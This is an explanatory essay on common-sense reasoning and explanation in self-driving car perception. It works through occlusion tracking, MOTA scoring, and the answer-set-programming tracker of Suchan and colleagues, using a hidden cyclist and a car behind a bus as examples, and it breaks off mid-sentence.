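# Common Sense and Explanation in the Vision of Self-Driving Cars

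## What a self-driving car's perception does, and what is disputed

A self-driving car has to work out from its cameras and other sensors what is on the road around it, where each thing is and how it is moving. Engineers call this perception, and most of it now relies on neural networks trained on large driving datasets. Some researchers argue that training is not enough, and that the car's software should also contain explicit, human-readable knowledge about objects, space and events, use it to interpret the networks' output, and explain its conclusions. They call this semantic vision.

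*Out of Sight But Not Out of Mind* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2019) opens its argument with an ordinary traffic scene. A car ahead is signalling a right turn, and a cyclist is riding straight on, in front of that car and to its right. As the car turns, it blocks the view of the cyclist for a while, and then the cyclist reappears.

While the turning car hides the cyclist, a human driver following behind takes for granted that the cyclist is still there, roughly where their speed would have carried them. Anyone about to pull forward should expect the cyclist, but an automated car's camera image doesn't show them. At 30 frames a second, two seconds behind the turning car means 60 consecutive frames in which a detector can't find the cyclist. Anything the software's running record of the scene contains about the cyclist during that time has to come from something other than the current image,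 and much of the dispute is about where it should come from.

### The chain from sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply raw data. Perception turns the data into a list of objects with their types, positions and speeds, and marks out where the car can drive. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path for the car, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

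Each module relies on the output of the one before it. If perception misses the cyclist, prediction cannot forecast the cyclist's movement, and the planner may plot a path straight through the cyclist's position. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors across modules among the design's weaknesses. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning.

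End-to-end driving, in which one trained network turns sensor data into a driving path or controls, grew out of these complaints. It still has the cyclist problem, because the network must carry forward information about a person who is no longer visible. It would hold that information in learned numbers inside the network, whereas the modular design stores it as an entry on a list that an engineer can look up.

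### Detections and tracks

In the modular design, perception usually builds its object list in two steps. First, a neural network called a detector processes one video frame and returns a detection for each object it finds. Each detection includes a box around the object, a type such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score. A tracker then links detections across successive frames into tracks, each recording one object's positions.

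The hard part of tracking is identity maintenance, which means keeping the same track for an object through missed detections and occlusion (when another object hides it). In the cyclist scene, a good tracker keeps one track with a gap in it, while a poor one starts a second track when the cyclist reappears, as if this were a different person.

SORT (Simple Online and Realtime Tracking), a deliberately lean tracker, shows the mechanics. For every existing track it first predicts where the box should be in the new frame. It does this with a Kalman filter, a procedure that turns a series of noisy measurements into running estimates and attaches an uncertainty to each. SORT assumes that a box keeps a constant velocity from one frame to the next, as *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) describes. For the horizontal position $x$ and a velocity $v$ in pixels per frame,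 the prediction is

$$\hat{x}_t = x_{t-1} + v_{t-1}$$

and when a detection arrives at position $z_t$, the filter corrects the prediction:

$$x_t = \hat{x}_t + K_t\,(z_t - \hat{x}_t)$$

The weight $K_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the prediction is less certain relative to the detection. Suppose the cyclist's box was at pixel 400 and moving 6 pixels per frame. The filter predicts 406. If the detector puts the box at 410 and the weight is 0.5, the new estimate is 408.

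Once the turning car blocks the view, there is no $z_t$ and therefore no correction. The filter can keep predicting from the last estimated velocity, but the uncertainty grows with every frame. These equations don't represent *why* the detection is missing, so the filter treats a detector fault and a passing car the same way.

The tracker also has to decide which detection belongs to which track. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

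$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020), the extended version of the 2019 paper, gives box sizes for a bus in a street scene. The predicted box is 915 pixels wide and 350 high, and the detector's box is 992 by 333. They overlap in a region of 915 by 333 pixels, an area of 304,695. Together they cover 320,250 + 330,336 − 304,695 = 345,891. The IoU is about 0.88, which makes this an easy match.

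At that same moment, a car is passing behind the bus. Its predicted box overlaps the bus detection with an IoU of only 0.03, and the detector finds no car anywhere in the frame, so the car's track has no matching detection. SORT can score every possible pairing and choose the best set with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, but overlap scores alone don't explain why the track is unmatched. Suchan and colleagues do the matching with a logic program that has to explain it.

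### How researchers score a tracker

The standard score in this literature is multi-object tracking accuracy, or MOTA, which Bernardin and Stiefelhagen (2008), in *Evaluating Multiple Object Tracking Performance*, introduced:

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \left(m_t + fp_t + mme_t\right)}{\sum_t g_t}$$

For each frame $t$, $m_t$ counts the misses (real objects that the tracker did not report), $fp_t$ the false alarms (reported objects that do not exist), and $mme_t$ the mismatches, which later papers call identity switches. The denominator is the number of real objects in each frame, summed over all frames. A perfect tracker scores 1, or 100%. *MOTChallenge* (2020) points out that the score can fall below zero when the errors outnumber the objects.

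Bernardin and Stiefelhagen give a small case. Four objects are visible for four frames and the tracker finds none of them. One object remains for another four frames and the tracker follows it without a mistake. That makes 16 misses out of 20 objects, a miss rate of 80%, and with no other errors a MOTA of 20%. (Averaging the miss rate frame by frame would have given a flattering 50%, which is why the formula sums first and divides afterwards.)

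Bernardin and Stiefelhagen define this score over the visible objects in each frame, so unless the annotators also mark hidden ones, a tracker isn't penalized for forgetting the cyclist while the car is in the way. If the cyclist reappears and gets a new identity, the formula counts one mismatch, at the frame where the identity changes. In a benchmark with tens of thousands of object appearances, one mismatch barely changes the score. *MOTChallenge* acknowledges the criticism that MOTA does not balance the different kinds of error properly, though in 2020 it still treated MOTA as the most expressive single measure. A companion measure, MOTP (multi-object tracking precision), measures only how accurately the tracker places the objects it has matched.

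### Common sense, abduction, explanation

In this field, common sense means the everyday knowledge that people use without being told. One of the deliberately silly examples that Davis and Marcus gave in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015) is whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Their example from vision is more relevant to driving. People who look at a photograph of a kitchen infer that there is a table under the tablecloth and a hot-water knob behind the dish rack, although neither is visible. The hidden cyclist calls for the same kind of inference, but the cyclist is also moving. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis credit the computer scientist John McCarthy with identifying the problem of common sense in 1959.

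Abduction is inference from an observation to the hypothesis that best explains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of coming down in the morning to a plate, breadcrumbs, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton, and concluding that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar might have stopped to eat, but that explanation is more contrived. The conclusion does not follow logically from the evidence, as it would in deduction, and it is not based only on observed frequencies, as it would be in induction. A new fact can also overturn it.

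Detections of the cyclist stop just as the turning car's box covers the place where the cyclist should be. The car may be hiding the cyclist, the detector may have failed, or the cyclist may have left the camera's field of view. The first hypothesis fits best, though a later frame may overturn it. Abduction is also limited to picking the best of the hypotheses that somebody thought to consider, a known weakness that the encyclopedia entry discusses. If the cyclist has fallen off behind the car, and falling is not among the hypotheses, the chosen explanation will be incomplete at best.

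"Explanation" has two uses here that are easily confused. Suchan and colleagues use it to mean a set of tracks together with the events that account for them, for instance that one car became hidden behind another at a certain frame. This explains the *scene*. A passenger or a crash investigator is more likely to ask why the car braked. The answer has to explain a *decision*, which depends on the planner as well as on perception. An explanation of a decision is faithful if it states what actually produced the decision. A plausible account that the software generates afterwards may or may not be faithful.

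By "semantic" in semantic vision, Suchan and colleagues mean knowledge about what objects are doing, such as that one thing can pass behind another and come out again. This differs from semantic segmentation, a routine computer vision task in which a network labels each pixel of an image by class, such as road, pavement, building, car or person. Segmentation cannot label a fully hidden cyclist, because no pixels in the image show the cyclist. Suchan and colleagues do run a segmentation network, but only as one source of input, alongside the object detector and a lane detector.

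### The dispute

In the 2019 paper, Suchan and colleagues described their work as "driven by semantics, commonsense and explainability", and cited Davis and Marcus for the phrase. They paired neural detectors with answer set programming, a logic programming method in which a solver finds the sets of conclusions that satisfy all the stated rules. Systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules are called neurosymbolic. In the extended version, they more openly oppose end-to-end driving, which they describe as generally a black box.

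Since then, the industry has mostly moved away from explicit reasoning. Nebot and Berrio Perez report that in 2024 Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software. Work on explicit reasoning continues on a smaller scale. *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (2026) cites Suchan and colleagues and, like them, applies explicit reasoning to a detector's output.

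There are now three positions. Advocates of semantic vision believe perception should interpret the detectors' output using explicit knowledge that people can read and check. Advocates of learned perception, which its critics call purely statistical, believe its behaviour should come from training on data, with no hand-written knowledge of the world. A third group believes that models trained on text and images already contain much of the common sense a driver needs, and that a car can use it through a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces words and driving actions.

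Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's robotaxi system as neither purely modular nor purely end-to-end. A learned encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data, and its outputs include detected objects. A vision-language model handles rare situations that require wider knowledge. Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear.

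The three positions differ on four questions. The first is whether explicit reasoning makes perception more accurate, and whether the gain will last as detectors and trackers improve. The second is whether self-driving cars crash because they lack common sense, and whether any of the three approaches would have prevented those crashes. The third is who needs an explanation from such a car, and whether the explanation it gives matches what produced the decision. The fourth is what studies of people can add. Suchan and colleagues ended the 2019 paper by calling for research on how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians interact in slow, crowded streets, including their gestures and where they look. How much of that a car could learn from driving data alone is still an open question.

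## The argument that driving needs common sense and explanation

Suchan and colleagues treat the hidden cyclist as one of many moments in driving that are mundane and safety-critical at once. Others on their list are a car ahead that stops suddenly, an object that blocks the lane, and a person climbing out of a parked vehicle. Their case for semantic vision starts from such moments and runs roughly like this:

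1. In ordinary traffic, the camera image often lacks something that the driver needs to know.
2. People make up for this with everyday knowledge of how objects persist, move and block one another from view.
3. A neural detector reports what it finds in each frame, and holds no such knowledge in a form that anyone can read or correct.
4. A car that shares the road with people has to account for its behaviour to passengers, investigators, insurers and licensing authorities.
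5. A logic program can hold the missing knowledge, apply it at video speed and list the events behind each conclusion.

Bhatt and Suchan conclude that a self-driving car's perception should combine neural detectors with explicit knowledge about space and motion. In *Cognitive Vision and Perception* (2020), they hold that explainable vision needs both. In *Neurosymbolic Visual Commonsense* (2024), Bhatt adds that deep learning has made symbolic methods more important, because they can now build on capable networks.

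### Five abilities

The extended paper lists five abilities the software should have, starting with filling in missing information. While the turning car blocks the view of the cyclist, the software should keep estimating where the cyclist is and where and when they will reappear, so that the planner can leave room for them.

Perception should also maintain identity "at a semantic level", even when the boxes no longer line up. Suppose the cyclist stuck out an arm to signal a turn just before the car blocked the view. If the software opens a new track when the cyclist reappears, the signal stays with the old track, and the planner receives a cyclist with no recorded signal.

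Default assumptions are those a driver accepts until there is evidence against them. For example, a driver assumes that a parked car will stay parked, but drops that assumption when the car's indicator starts to flash. Logicians call this reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can remove a conclusion as well as add one. Answer set programming is appealing here in large part because it allows this, unlike classical deduction.

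The software's beliefs should also be consistent with one another and with how the world works. Objects move continuously, so a cyclist can't be to the left of a van in one frame and ten metres to its right in the next. A bicycle strapped to the back of a car moves with the car. If a van that was hiding a cyclist drives off and leaves an empty road, the software should stop believing the cyclist is there and look for another explanation for where the cyclist went.

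Finally, Suchan and colleagues want "what if" reasoning, in which the software runs through alternatives to choose its next step. A near-collision that they use to illustrate motion patterns shows why this would help. A car pulls into the left lane to overtake the car in front, which then pulls left too because a third car has stopped ahead of it. The overtaking car brakes hard and ends up in the oncoming lane. A driver who had asked what the car in front would do about the stopped one could have held back.

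"What if" reasoning is also the least developed of these abilities. The worked examples in the extended paper deal mainly with objects that go behind others, reappear, or drop out of the detections. Bhatt's 2024 statement of the abilities includes "what if" reasoning, but *ASP-Driven Visual Commonsense*, a 2025 paper by Suchan, Bhatt and Monsen, lists only the other four. The 2025 paper compares the whole set to a human driver's "space-time mental model", an awareness of the situation that spans roughly four to six seconds of the immediate past and future. That is long enough to cover a cyclist who disappears for two seconds, but not a child who ran behind a hedge half a minute ago.

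### Four demands for explanation

Suchan and colleagues also set out four challenges concerning interpretability and explainability, and these ask for rather different things.

Explanation can mean interpreting the scene during the drive, for instance working out that a cyclist has gone behind another vehicle. The main user of that explanation is the self-driving car's own planner. Explanation can also mean analysing recordings afterwards. An investigator might want to find every moment in a month of driving when a cyclist came out from behind a vehicle close ahead, to diagnose a fault or settle a dispute. Searching by meaning like this is hard if the archive contains only pixels and steering angles.

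The third challenge is communication in natural language with passengers and other people. In an interview with Automotive Testing Technology International, Bhatt gives the example of a car that can show why it braked suddenly. The fourth is standards for licensing, which would require varied, realistic test data and some way to judge the quality of the data that manufacturers train on. Bhatt points out that nobody would let a person drive without a licence, and thinks self-driving cars should face at least the same demands. (The extended paper also leans on a German ethics commission's propositions about automated driving.)

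Suchan and colleagues complain that driving research concentrates on how fast to drive and which way to steer, and tests the result by "clocking mileage". They call the focus on speed and steering necessary but inadequate. Such measures can miss the reason a car slows down. Two cars might both slow down behind the turning car, one because its software inferred a hidden cyclist and the other because the turning car's bumper was too close. Their speed and steering would match on this occasion, but if the bumper were further away, only the first car would slow down.

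The complaint also applies to the extended paper. Its evaluation reports tracking accuracy, tracking precision and processing speed, which all bear on real-time interpretation, but it does not measure whether an investigator finds the right recording sooner or whether a passenger understands the car better. The paper supports those uses only by argument. The number of miles driven without injuring anyone is still a meaningful measure, however the software works inside.

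### Why data might not be enough

Nothing so far rules out a network that learns all five abilities from training. The best-known reason to doubt that it could comes from Davis and Marcus, who were writing about AI in general. They say that many domains have a few very common kinds of case and a "long tail" of vastly more kinds that are each very rare. Early progress is easy because the common cases make up most of the data, but it then slows because a significant share of the remaining problems are in the long tail. Their example is a robot waiter that should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. Few texts mention this, and the robot will rarely need to know it.

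People manage because they infer the cockroach rule from more general knowledge about insects, dirt and drinking, rather than storing the rule itself. Davis and Marcus suggest that an intelligent robot would do the same, but note that someone would first have to describe the general knowledge and build a powerful inference engine to use it.

Marcus and Davis returned to the subject in an essay around the end of 2024. They concede that newer language models no longer make the mistakes they had found in GPT-3 in 2020, but say that new ones keep turning up. One model's answer seemed to imply that an astronaut on the far side of the moon could see the earth. These tests are now two years old and used models that have long since been superseded, so they are little guide to what a current model would get wrong. The long-tail argument doesn't depend on them. If it is right, rare cases will keep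 causing trouble after common ones have stopped, which researchers can check.

Davis and Marcus only partly support the case for semantic vision, because they are equally critical of knowledge that experts write by hand. They single out qualitative spatial reasoning, the study of relations such as "overlaps" and "inside", as a field with more than a thousand papers and very little connection to any commonsense problem that might ever arise. Suchan and colleagues take their spatial relations from this field and apply them to real traffic video, which answers part of the criticism. The other part concerns scale. Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense down, began in 1984. Its 2012 public release contained 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, but in 2015 Davis and Marcus could find no systematic published evaluation of what it could do. They also suspect that most of the benefit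 of encoding common sense comes only after a large fraction of the work is done.

### When the routine breaks down

Brachman and Levesque (2021) argue in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* that AI has succeeded mostly through expertise, which is brittle and fails just beyond its own boundaries. This may not matter for a chess program, which deals only with the board, but a self-driving car meets dogs, odd weather and other drivers, and has nothing to fall back on when its expertise doesn't cover the situation.

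"Common Sense and Explanation in the Vision of Self-Driving Cars" defines common sense as the ability to use everyday, experiential knowledge effectively to achieve ordinary, practical goals. It says that people drive mostly by routine and use common sense when something unusual interrupts that routine. Common sense quickly supplies a plausible explanation or a next step, and if that fails, people turn to slower analysis.

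The publisher's description of Brachman and Levesque's *Machines like Us* (2022) gives the example of a car that waits indefinitely at a traffic light stuck on red. TechTarget's *The need for common sense in AI systems* reports two more of their cases, a road closed for a parade and a crowded school pickup. The car at the stuck light has perceived everything correctly, but it doesn't infer that a light that never changes is probably broken, or work out what to do next. The example therefore supports common sense in the decision-making software, but gives no particular support to semantic vision.

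Brachman and Levesque also deny that a store of facts, however large, amounts to common sense. They describe logic-based systems as "fact calculators" that take axioms from a user and return inferences. Such a calculator has no goals of its own and no way to decide which knowledge is relevant now. This criticism applies only partly to the program by Suchan and colleagues, because it does the same job on every frame. But it does that job because its designers decided in advance what it should reason about. In a review of the 2022 book, Kautz cautions that the symbolic approach dominated AI until 2012, and that neural networks then solved problems it had long failed to solve.

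### Checking whether an output makes sense

A more modest use of common sense is to leave the network as it is and check what comes out. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, her doctoral thesis at MIT, built what she calls reasonableness monitors. If a vision system reports a mailbox crossing the street, the monitor goes through these steps:

- It splits the description into an actor (the mailbox), an action (crossing) and a place or object (the street).
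- It looks up "cross" in ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, and matches it to the nearest of a handful of basic physical actions, in this case moving.
- It checks the actor against the constraints on that action. People, animals and vehicles can move themselves, but a mailbox can't, so the monitor judges the report unreasonable and gives that as its reason.

If the report includes a hurricane, the verdict on the mailbox crossing the street changes, because an outside force can push a mailbox. The monitor gets this right because Gilpin hard-coded a short list of extreme conditions, namely hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods. It misjudged 18 of 100 test cases, which would be far too many for a device that had to judge every frame.

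Gilpin's *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection* combines several monitors and applies them to a simulation of the March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the simulation, the vision system keeps switching between "vehicle", "bike" and "unknown object", while the lidar reports a large moving object. The monitors discount the vision system, because no commonsense fact links those labels, and trust the lidar. The combined system recommends that the car veer and slow down. The recommendation is sensible, but Gilpin wrote the rules by hand when the cause of the crash was already known. A reasonable-sounding rule can also easily leave out an obvious case. As printed, her safety rule, which she offers as a demonstration, counts an object as a threat only if it is moving, nearby and large, so a person standing still in the lane would not qualify.

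Others have been more confident about writing such rules. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), which describes a driving system based on commonsense rules, reports that this knowledge "can be modeled with relative ease". In its example, the car misreads a speed limit of 35 as 85, and a rule that cities don't have limits of 85 would catch the mistake. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, turns a vision model's detections into logical facts and checks them against rules about traffic lights and how vehicles behave near obstacles. In driving simulator tests, the size of the improvement depended strongly on how many frames the rules applied to.

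The most ambitious restatement, *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (January 2026), sets out to write rules for "the entire class of possible misclassifications", with 100% accuracy and full autonomy as the ultimate goal. If Davis and Marcus are right about the long tail, that goal can't be reached, because the rule writers face the same endless supply of rare cases as the people who collect training data. But an incomplete set of rules can still be useful, since a rule that catches one kind of misread sign helps on its own, provided it rarely overrules a correct reading. This is the best reply to Davis and Marcus's suspicion that adding a little common sense is of little use.

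### Three claims that need separate support

Much of this writing conflates three claims: that driving needs common sense, that someone has to write that common sense down, and that a car can explain only what someone has written down. A reader can accept any one and reject the other two.

The claim that driving needs common sense holds only if cars keep meeting situations nobody prepared for, and if handling them takes knowledge that isn't in the current image. Both conditions seem to be met. The claim also requires that the car has no easier option, such as stopping and asking a remote operator for help. Stopping may work well at a stuck traffic light or a parade. It doesn't work for the hidden cyclist, because the car has to suspect that someone is there before it has a reason to stop. The claim is therefore strongest for cases like this one, which Suchan and colleagues chose. But it concerns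 what the car can do, not how it does it. Brachman and Levesque define common sense as an ability, so a trained network that reliably allowed for hidden cyclists would have that part of it.

This argument supports explicit rules only if training won't supply the knowledge and people can write enough of it down. Davis and Marcus give good reasons to believe the first condition and equally good reasons to doubt the second. Suchan and colleagues partly avoid this difficulty. The rule that an object still exists when it passes behind another covers buses, vans and hedges, including combinations that no dataset contains, so the number of rare objects hardly matters for this rule.

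However, driving video is full of examples of the same regularity. Vehicles disappear behind other vehicles and reappear on almost every drive, and the recording shows what happened each time. The knowledge that is easiest to write down is probably also the easiest to learn. Mailboxes in hurricanes are hard to learn about, but people are also unlikely to think of writing a rule for them. The long-tail argument therefore can't establish whether explicit rules help with hidden road users, which has to be measured.

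The claim about explanation depends on different premises, namely that a faithful explanation has to cite knowledge in human-readable form and that nobody can recover such an explanation from a trained network. Gilpin accepts that some networks may be too opaque to explain. She also distinguishes justifying an output, which means saying whether it is reasonable, from explaining it, which also means giving causes, context or consequences. Her monitor can justify rejecting the report of a walking mailbox without any information about why the network produced it.

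Vision-language-action models also challenge the claim, since they write out reasons for their driving although nobody gave them explicit rules. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests automatic monitors that check whether these reasons agree with the path the model plans. The best monitor, which used the language model Opus 5.5 as a judge and had information about the car's position in its lane, reached an F1 score of 0.82. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect.) So people can check learned explanations for consistency, with some errors, but agreement with the path does not prove that an explanation gives the model's actual reasons.

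A logic program has an advantage here. When it infers that a car went behind a bus, the rule it cites is the rule that produced the inference. This explains only the reasoning between detection and planning, not why the detector reported a bus. The extended paper suggests that the control system could use the program's warnings about hidden road users, but to explain a sudden stop, as in Bhatt's example, the planner would also have to record what produced its decision.

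Within those limits, the argument from explanation doesn't depend on the argument from accuracy. Someone who expects trained networks to keep track of hidden cyclists well could still want explicit rules, because an investigator can read them after a crash. That person would then have to say how much accuracy, if any, they would give up for readable rules.

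## How a logic program infers that a hidden car is still there

Such an investigator would read a few fairly plain rules. In the program that Suchan and colleagues describe in the extended paper, one rule lets a road user go behind another when their boxes overlap in the image, a second states what becomes true once that happens, and a third lets the hidden road user come out again. On every video frame, the program compares the detector's results with where the existing tracks should be, and it must account for each mismatch.

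### Answer set programming in miniature

A logic program consists of facts and rules. Each rule has a conclusion, then the sign `:-`, which reads as "if", and then its conditions. The word `not` in a condition means that the program has no grounds for a conclusion, which is weaker than proof that the conclusion is false. Here is a toy program about a car that the detector has stopped reporting:

```
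hidden :- not missed.
missed :- not hidden.
```

The first rule is that something is hiding the car unless there are grounds to think the detector missed it. The second is that the detector missed the car unless there are grounds to think something is hiding it. An answer set is a set of conclusions that satisfies every rule and contains nothing the rules don't support. This program has two, one containing only `hidden` and the other only `missed`. The empty set fails because both rules would then require a conclusion, and the set with both fails because each conclusion blocks the rule that supports the other. So the program doesn't determine what happened to the car, but it gives the solver two consistent explanations to compare.

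Programmers usually get the same effect with a choice rule. The rule `1 {hidden; missed} 1` makes the solver pick at least one and at most one item from the braces. An integrity constraint is a rule with no conclusion, and it removes any answer set that meets its conditions. For example, `:- hidden, not overlap.` removes answer sets in which the car is hidden but no other object's box overlaps the car's. If several answer sets remain, the solver scores them using optimisation statements and returns the best. Suchan and colleagues use a solver called Clingo.

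### Events, and facts that last

If a car goes behind a bus at frame 235, it is still behind the bus at frame 236 even though nothing new has happened. Logic doesn't supply this for free, and nobody could write a separate rule for every fact that stays the same from each moment to the next. (Logicians call this the frame problem. The name has nothing to do with video.)

The event calculus, a logical notation that dates from the 1980s, deals with it. Shanahan, in *Robotics and the Common Sense Informatic Situation* (1996), gives a compact version. Events happen at a moment. Fluents are properties that can hold at some times and not at others, such as "the car is visible". The central axiom is

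$$\text{HoldsAt}(f,t_2) \leftarrow \text{Happens}(a,t_1) \wedge \text{Initiates}(a,f,t_1) \wedge t_1 < t_2 \wedge \neg\,\text{Clipped}(t_1,f,t_2)$$

In words, the fluent $f$ holds at time $t_2$ if an event $a$ at an earlier time $t_1$ made $f$ true and nothing interrupted $f$ between $t_1$ and $t_2$. Shanahan calls this persistence the common sense law of inertia. A matching axiom covers fluents that an event makes false.

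Suchan and colleagues use a variant in which a fluent can take more than two values. A track's visibility can be full, partial or none. When the program infers that a car has gone behind a bus, it sets the car's visibility to none, and that value holds until another event changes it. The program represents the car as still existing only by keeping its track on the list, with a note of what is hiding it.

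The extended paper lists five events. In the table, A and B are tracks.

| Event | When the program may use it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| `hides_behind(A, B)` | The boxes of A and B overlap, and neither track is already hidden | A becomes invisible, and hidden by B |
| `unhides_from_behind(A, B)` | A is invisible and B is not | A counts as visible again |
| `missing_detections(A)` | A is not hidden, and its track is not already interrupted | A's track counts as interrupted |
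| `enters_fov(A)` | A comes into the camera's field of view | A is in view |
| `leaves_fov(A)` | A goes out of the camera's field of view | A is out of view |

The paper gives detailed conditions for only the first three. Sample output from a motorway scene also contains the events `noise` and `recover`, which are not in the list.

The overlap condition is called `overlapping_top`, which the paper explains only as overlap. The name may refer to a depth cue. In both of the paper's worked examples, the hidden car's box ends higher in the picture than the box in front of it, as a more distant object's box would on a flat road.

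### One frame, from input to answer

The program starts each frame with facts giving the detections, a Kalman filter's predicted box for each existing track, and the intersection over union of each predicted box with each detection. The detections come from YOLOv3 in the main driving experiments. Clingo calculates in whole numbers, so an overlap of 0.88079 is entered as 88079. Each track also has a state. An active track is following detections, and a halted one is waiting for its object to reappear.

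Choice rules then generate every possible matching. For each track, the solver must pick exactly one of five actions:

- *assign* gives the track a detection from this frame;
- *halt* puts an active track on hold;
- *resume* gives a halted track a detection and sets it going again;
- *end* closes the track;
- *ignore* leaves it alone for this frame.

The solver must also pick exactly one action for each detection: assign it to an active track, use it to resume a halted track, start a new track with it, or ignore it. A detection therefore can't belong to two tracks.

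Even a quiet scene allows a lot of matchings. With six tracks and six detections, as in the bus example below, the number of ways to pair up all, some or none of them is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{6} \binom{6}{k}^{2} k! = 13{,}327$$

and that is before the solver decides what to do with whatever remains unpaired.

Integrity constraints remove nearly all of these. The solver can assign a detection to a track only if the track is active, the two have the same type, and both the detector's confidence and the overlap exceed thresholds. It can halt only active tracks, and it can end, resume or ignore only halted ones. It can start a new track only from a detection that is large enough and has high enough confidence. The paper doesn't give the thresholds.

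Whenever the solver halts a track, a further choice rule requires it to pick exactly one event that explains the halt, either that the object went behind another track or that the detector missed it. Suchan and colleagues emphasise that the program decides the matching and the explanation together, so it can choose only matchings that it can explain.

Clingo uses optimisation to choose the best answer. Each optimisation statement has a priority level, and lower levels only break ties at the levels above. The top level maximises the total overlap between tracks and their detections, and rewards each assignment. The next level applies a penalty of 10 points for every track or detection that the solver ignores. The lowest level applies a penalty of 5 points for starting a track, 5 for ending one and 1 for resuming one.

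Those last penalties are a large part of how the program maintains each car's identity. When a car comes out from behind a bus, resuming its old track adds a penalty of 1 point, while treating it as a new car adds 5 and the solver still has to deal with the old track. The program therefore favours matching the car to one already on its list.

### What counts as an explanation

Suchan and colleagues state the general condition as a formula:

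$$\Sigma \wedge \mathcal{H}^{events} \wedge \left[\mathcal{H}^{assign}_t \wedge \mathcal{H}^{events}_t\right] \models \mathcal{VO}_t \wedge \mathcal{P}_t \wedge \mathcal{ML}_t$$

$\Sigma$ is the background knowledge about space, motion and change, and $\mathcal{H}^{events}$ is the list of events the program has already inferred. The square brackets hold the new hypothesis for frame $t$, which consists of a matching and the events that explain it. The formula requires that the background knowledge, the past events and the new hypothesis together entail ($\models$) the frame's detections, predictions and overlap scores, which are on the right.

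The hypothesis must also be consistent with the background knowledge and the past events. Otherwise, any hypothesis that contradicted them would count as an explanation, because everything follows from a contradiction.

The running program meets this condition in a weaker sense than the formula implies. It takes the detections as facts, so it never has to use the hypothesis that a bus is present to derive that the detector should report one. In practice, a hypothesis accounts for a frame if every track and every detection has one permitted action and every halted track has an event.

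### The car behind the bus

The street scene with the bus shows the whole procedure. At frame 235 there are six tracks: a car, a bus, a person and three traffic lights. The detector returns six detections, namely a person, a bus and four traffic lights. These are the overlaps the paper gives, along with what the solver did:

| Track | Detection it overlaps | IoU | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (bus) | bus | 0.88 | assign |
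| 15 (person) | person | 0.82 | assign |
| 3 (traffic light) | traffic light | 0.95 | assign |
| 7 (traffic light) | traffic light | 0.90 | assign |
| 8 (traffic light) | traffic light | 0.99 | assign |
| 13 (car) | bus | 0.03 | halt |

For the car, the solver has no real choice. The only detection that overlaps its predicted box is the bus, which has the wrong type. The track is active, so the solver can't end, resume or ignore it, and halting is the only action left. (The fourth traffic light matches no track. The rules require the solver to start a track for it or ignore it, but the published answer lists neither.)

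The halt now needs an event. The car's predicted box runs from pixel 904 to pixel 1085 across the image, and the bus's from 48 to 963, so they share a strip 59 pixels wide. None of the other four tracks touches the car's box, which makes the bus the only thing the car could be behind. The program concludes:

```
occurs_at(hides_behind(trk_13, trk_12), 235)
```

However, the rules also allowed the other explanation, that the detector had missed the car. The paper lists no penalties that would make the solver choose one over the other. The earlier offline program did have such penalties, and they favoured occlusion by ten to one. This program probably used similar penalties to choose between "the bus hid it" and "the detector failed", so an investigator would need to see them.

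Both explanations may have been partly true. At frame 235, the bus covered only about a third of the car's width according to the predicted boxes, and about half according to the detected box. The detector had apparently lost a car that was still partly in view.

When the car reappears at frame 268, the detector reports a car, the solver resumes track 13, and the program records that the car has come out from behind the bus. The gap lasted 33 frames, or just over a second at 30 frames per second.

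The printed rules are less clear about why the track did not end during those 33 frames. In each frame, the solver had to end, resume or ignore the halted track. Ignoring is penalized at a higher priority level than ending, so based on the penalties alone, the solver should have ended the track at frame 236. Presumably an unprinted rule prevents this, for instance by letting a track end only if its object has left the camera's view.

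The printed conditions for resuming a track are also looser than they should be. The detection must have the right type and enough confidence, but it can be anywhere in the picture. If a different car had driven into view on the far side of the road at frame 250, the rules would have allowed the solver to resume track 13 with it, and the costs would have favored doing so. The rule for coming out of hiding also doesn't check that the vehicle a car emerges from behind is the one that was hiding it.

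When the events are correct, they form a log that a person can read and a computer can search. In a crowded scene from a pedestrian-tracking benchmark, track 34 goes behind track 16 at frame 283 and comes out at frame 293. Track 37 then goes behind track 34 at frame 296 and comes out at frame 311. A hidden track can't hide another one, so track 34 had to be visible again before it could account for the disappearance of track 37.

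### Predicting where a hidden car will come out

In a second example, a car turning left passes in front of another car, and the detector loses the car behind at frame 179. The lost car's predicted box has its top left corner at pixel (631, 471). The program infers that the turning car is hiding it, and uses this explanation to predict that it will reappear at frame 202, near (738, 495).

The prediction assumes constant velocity, so the two positions and the 23 frames between them give the speed:

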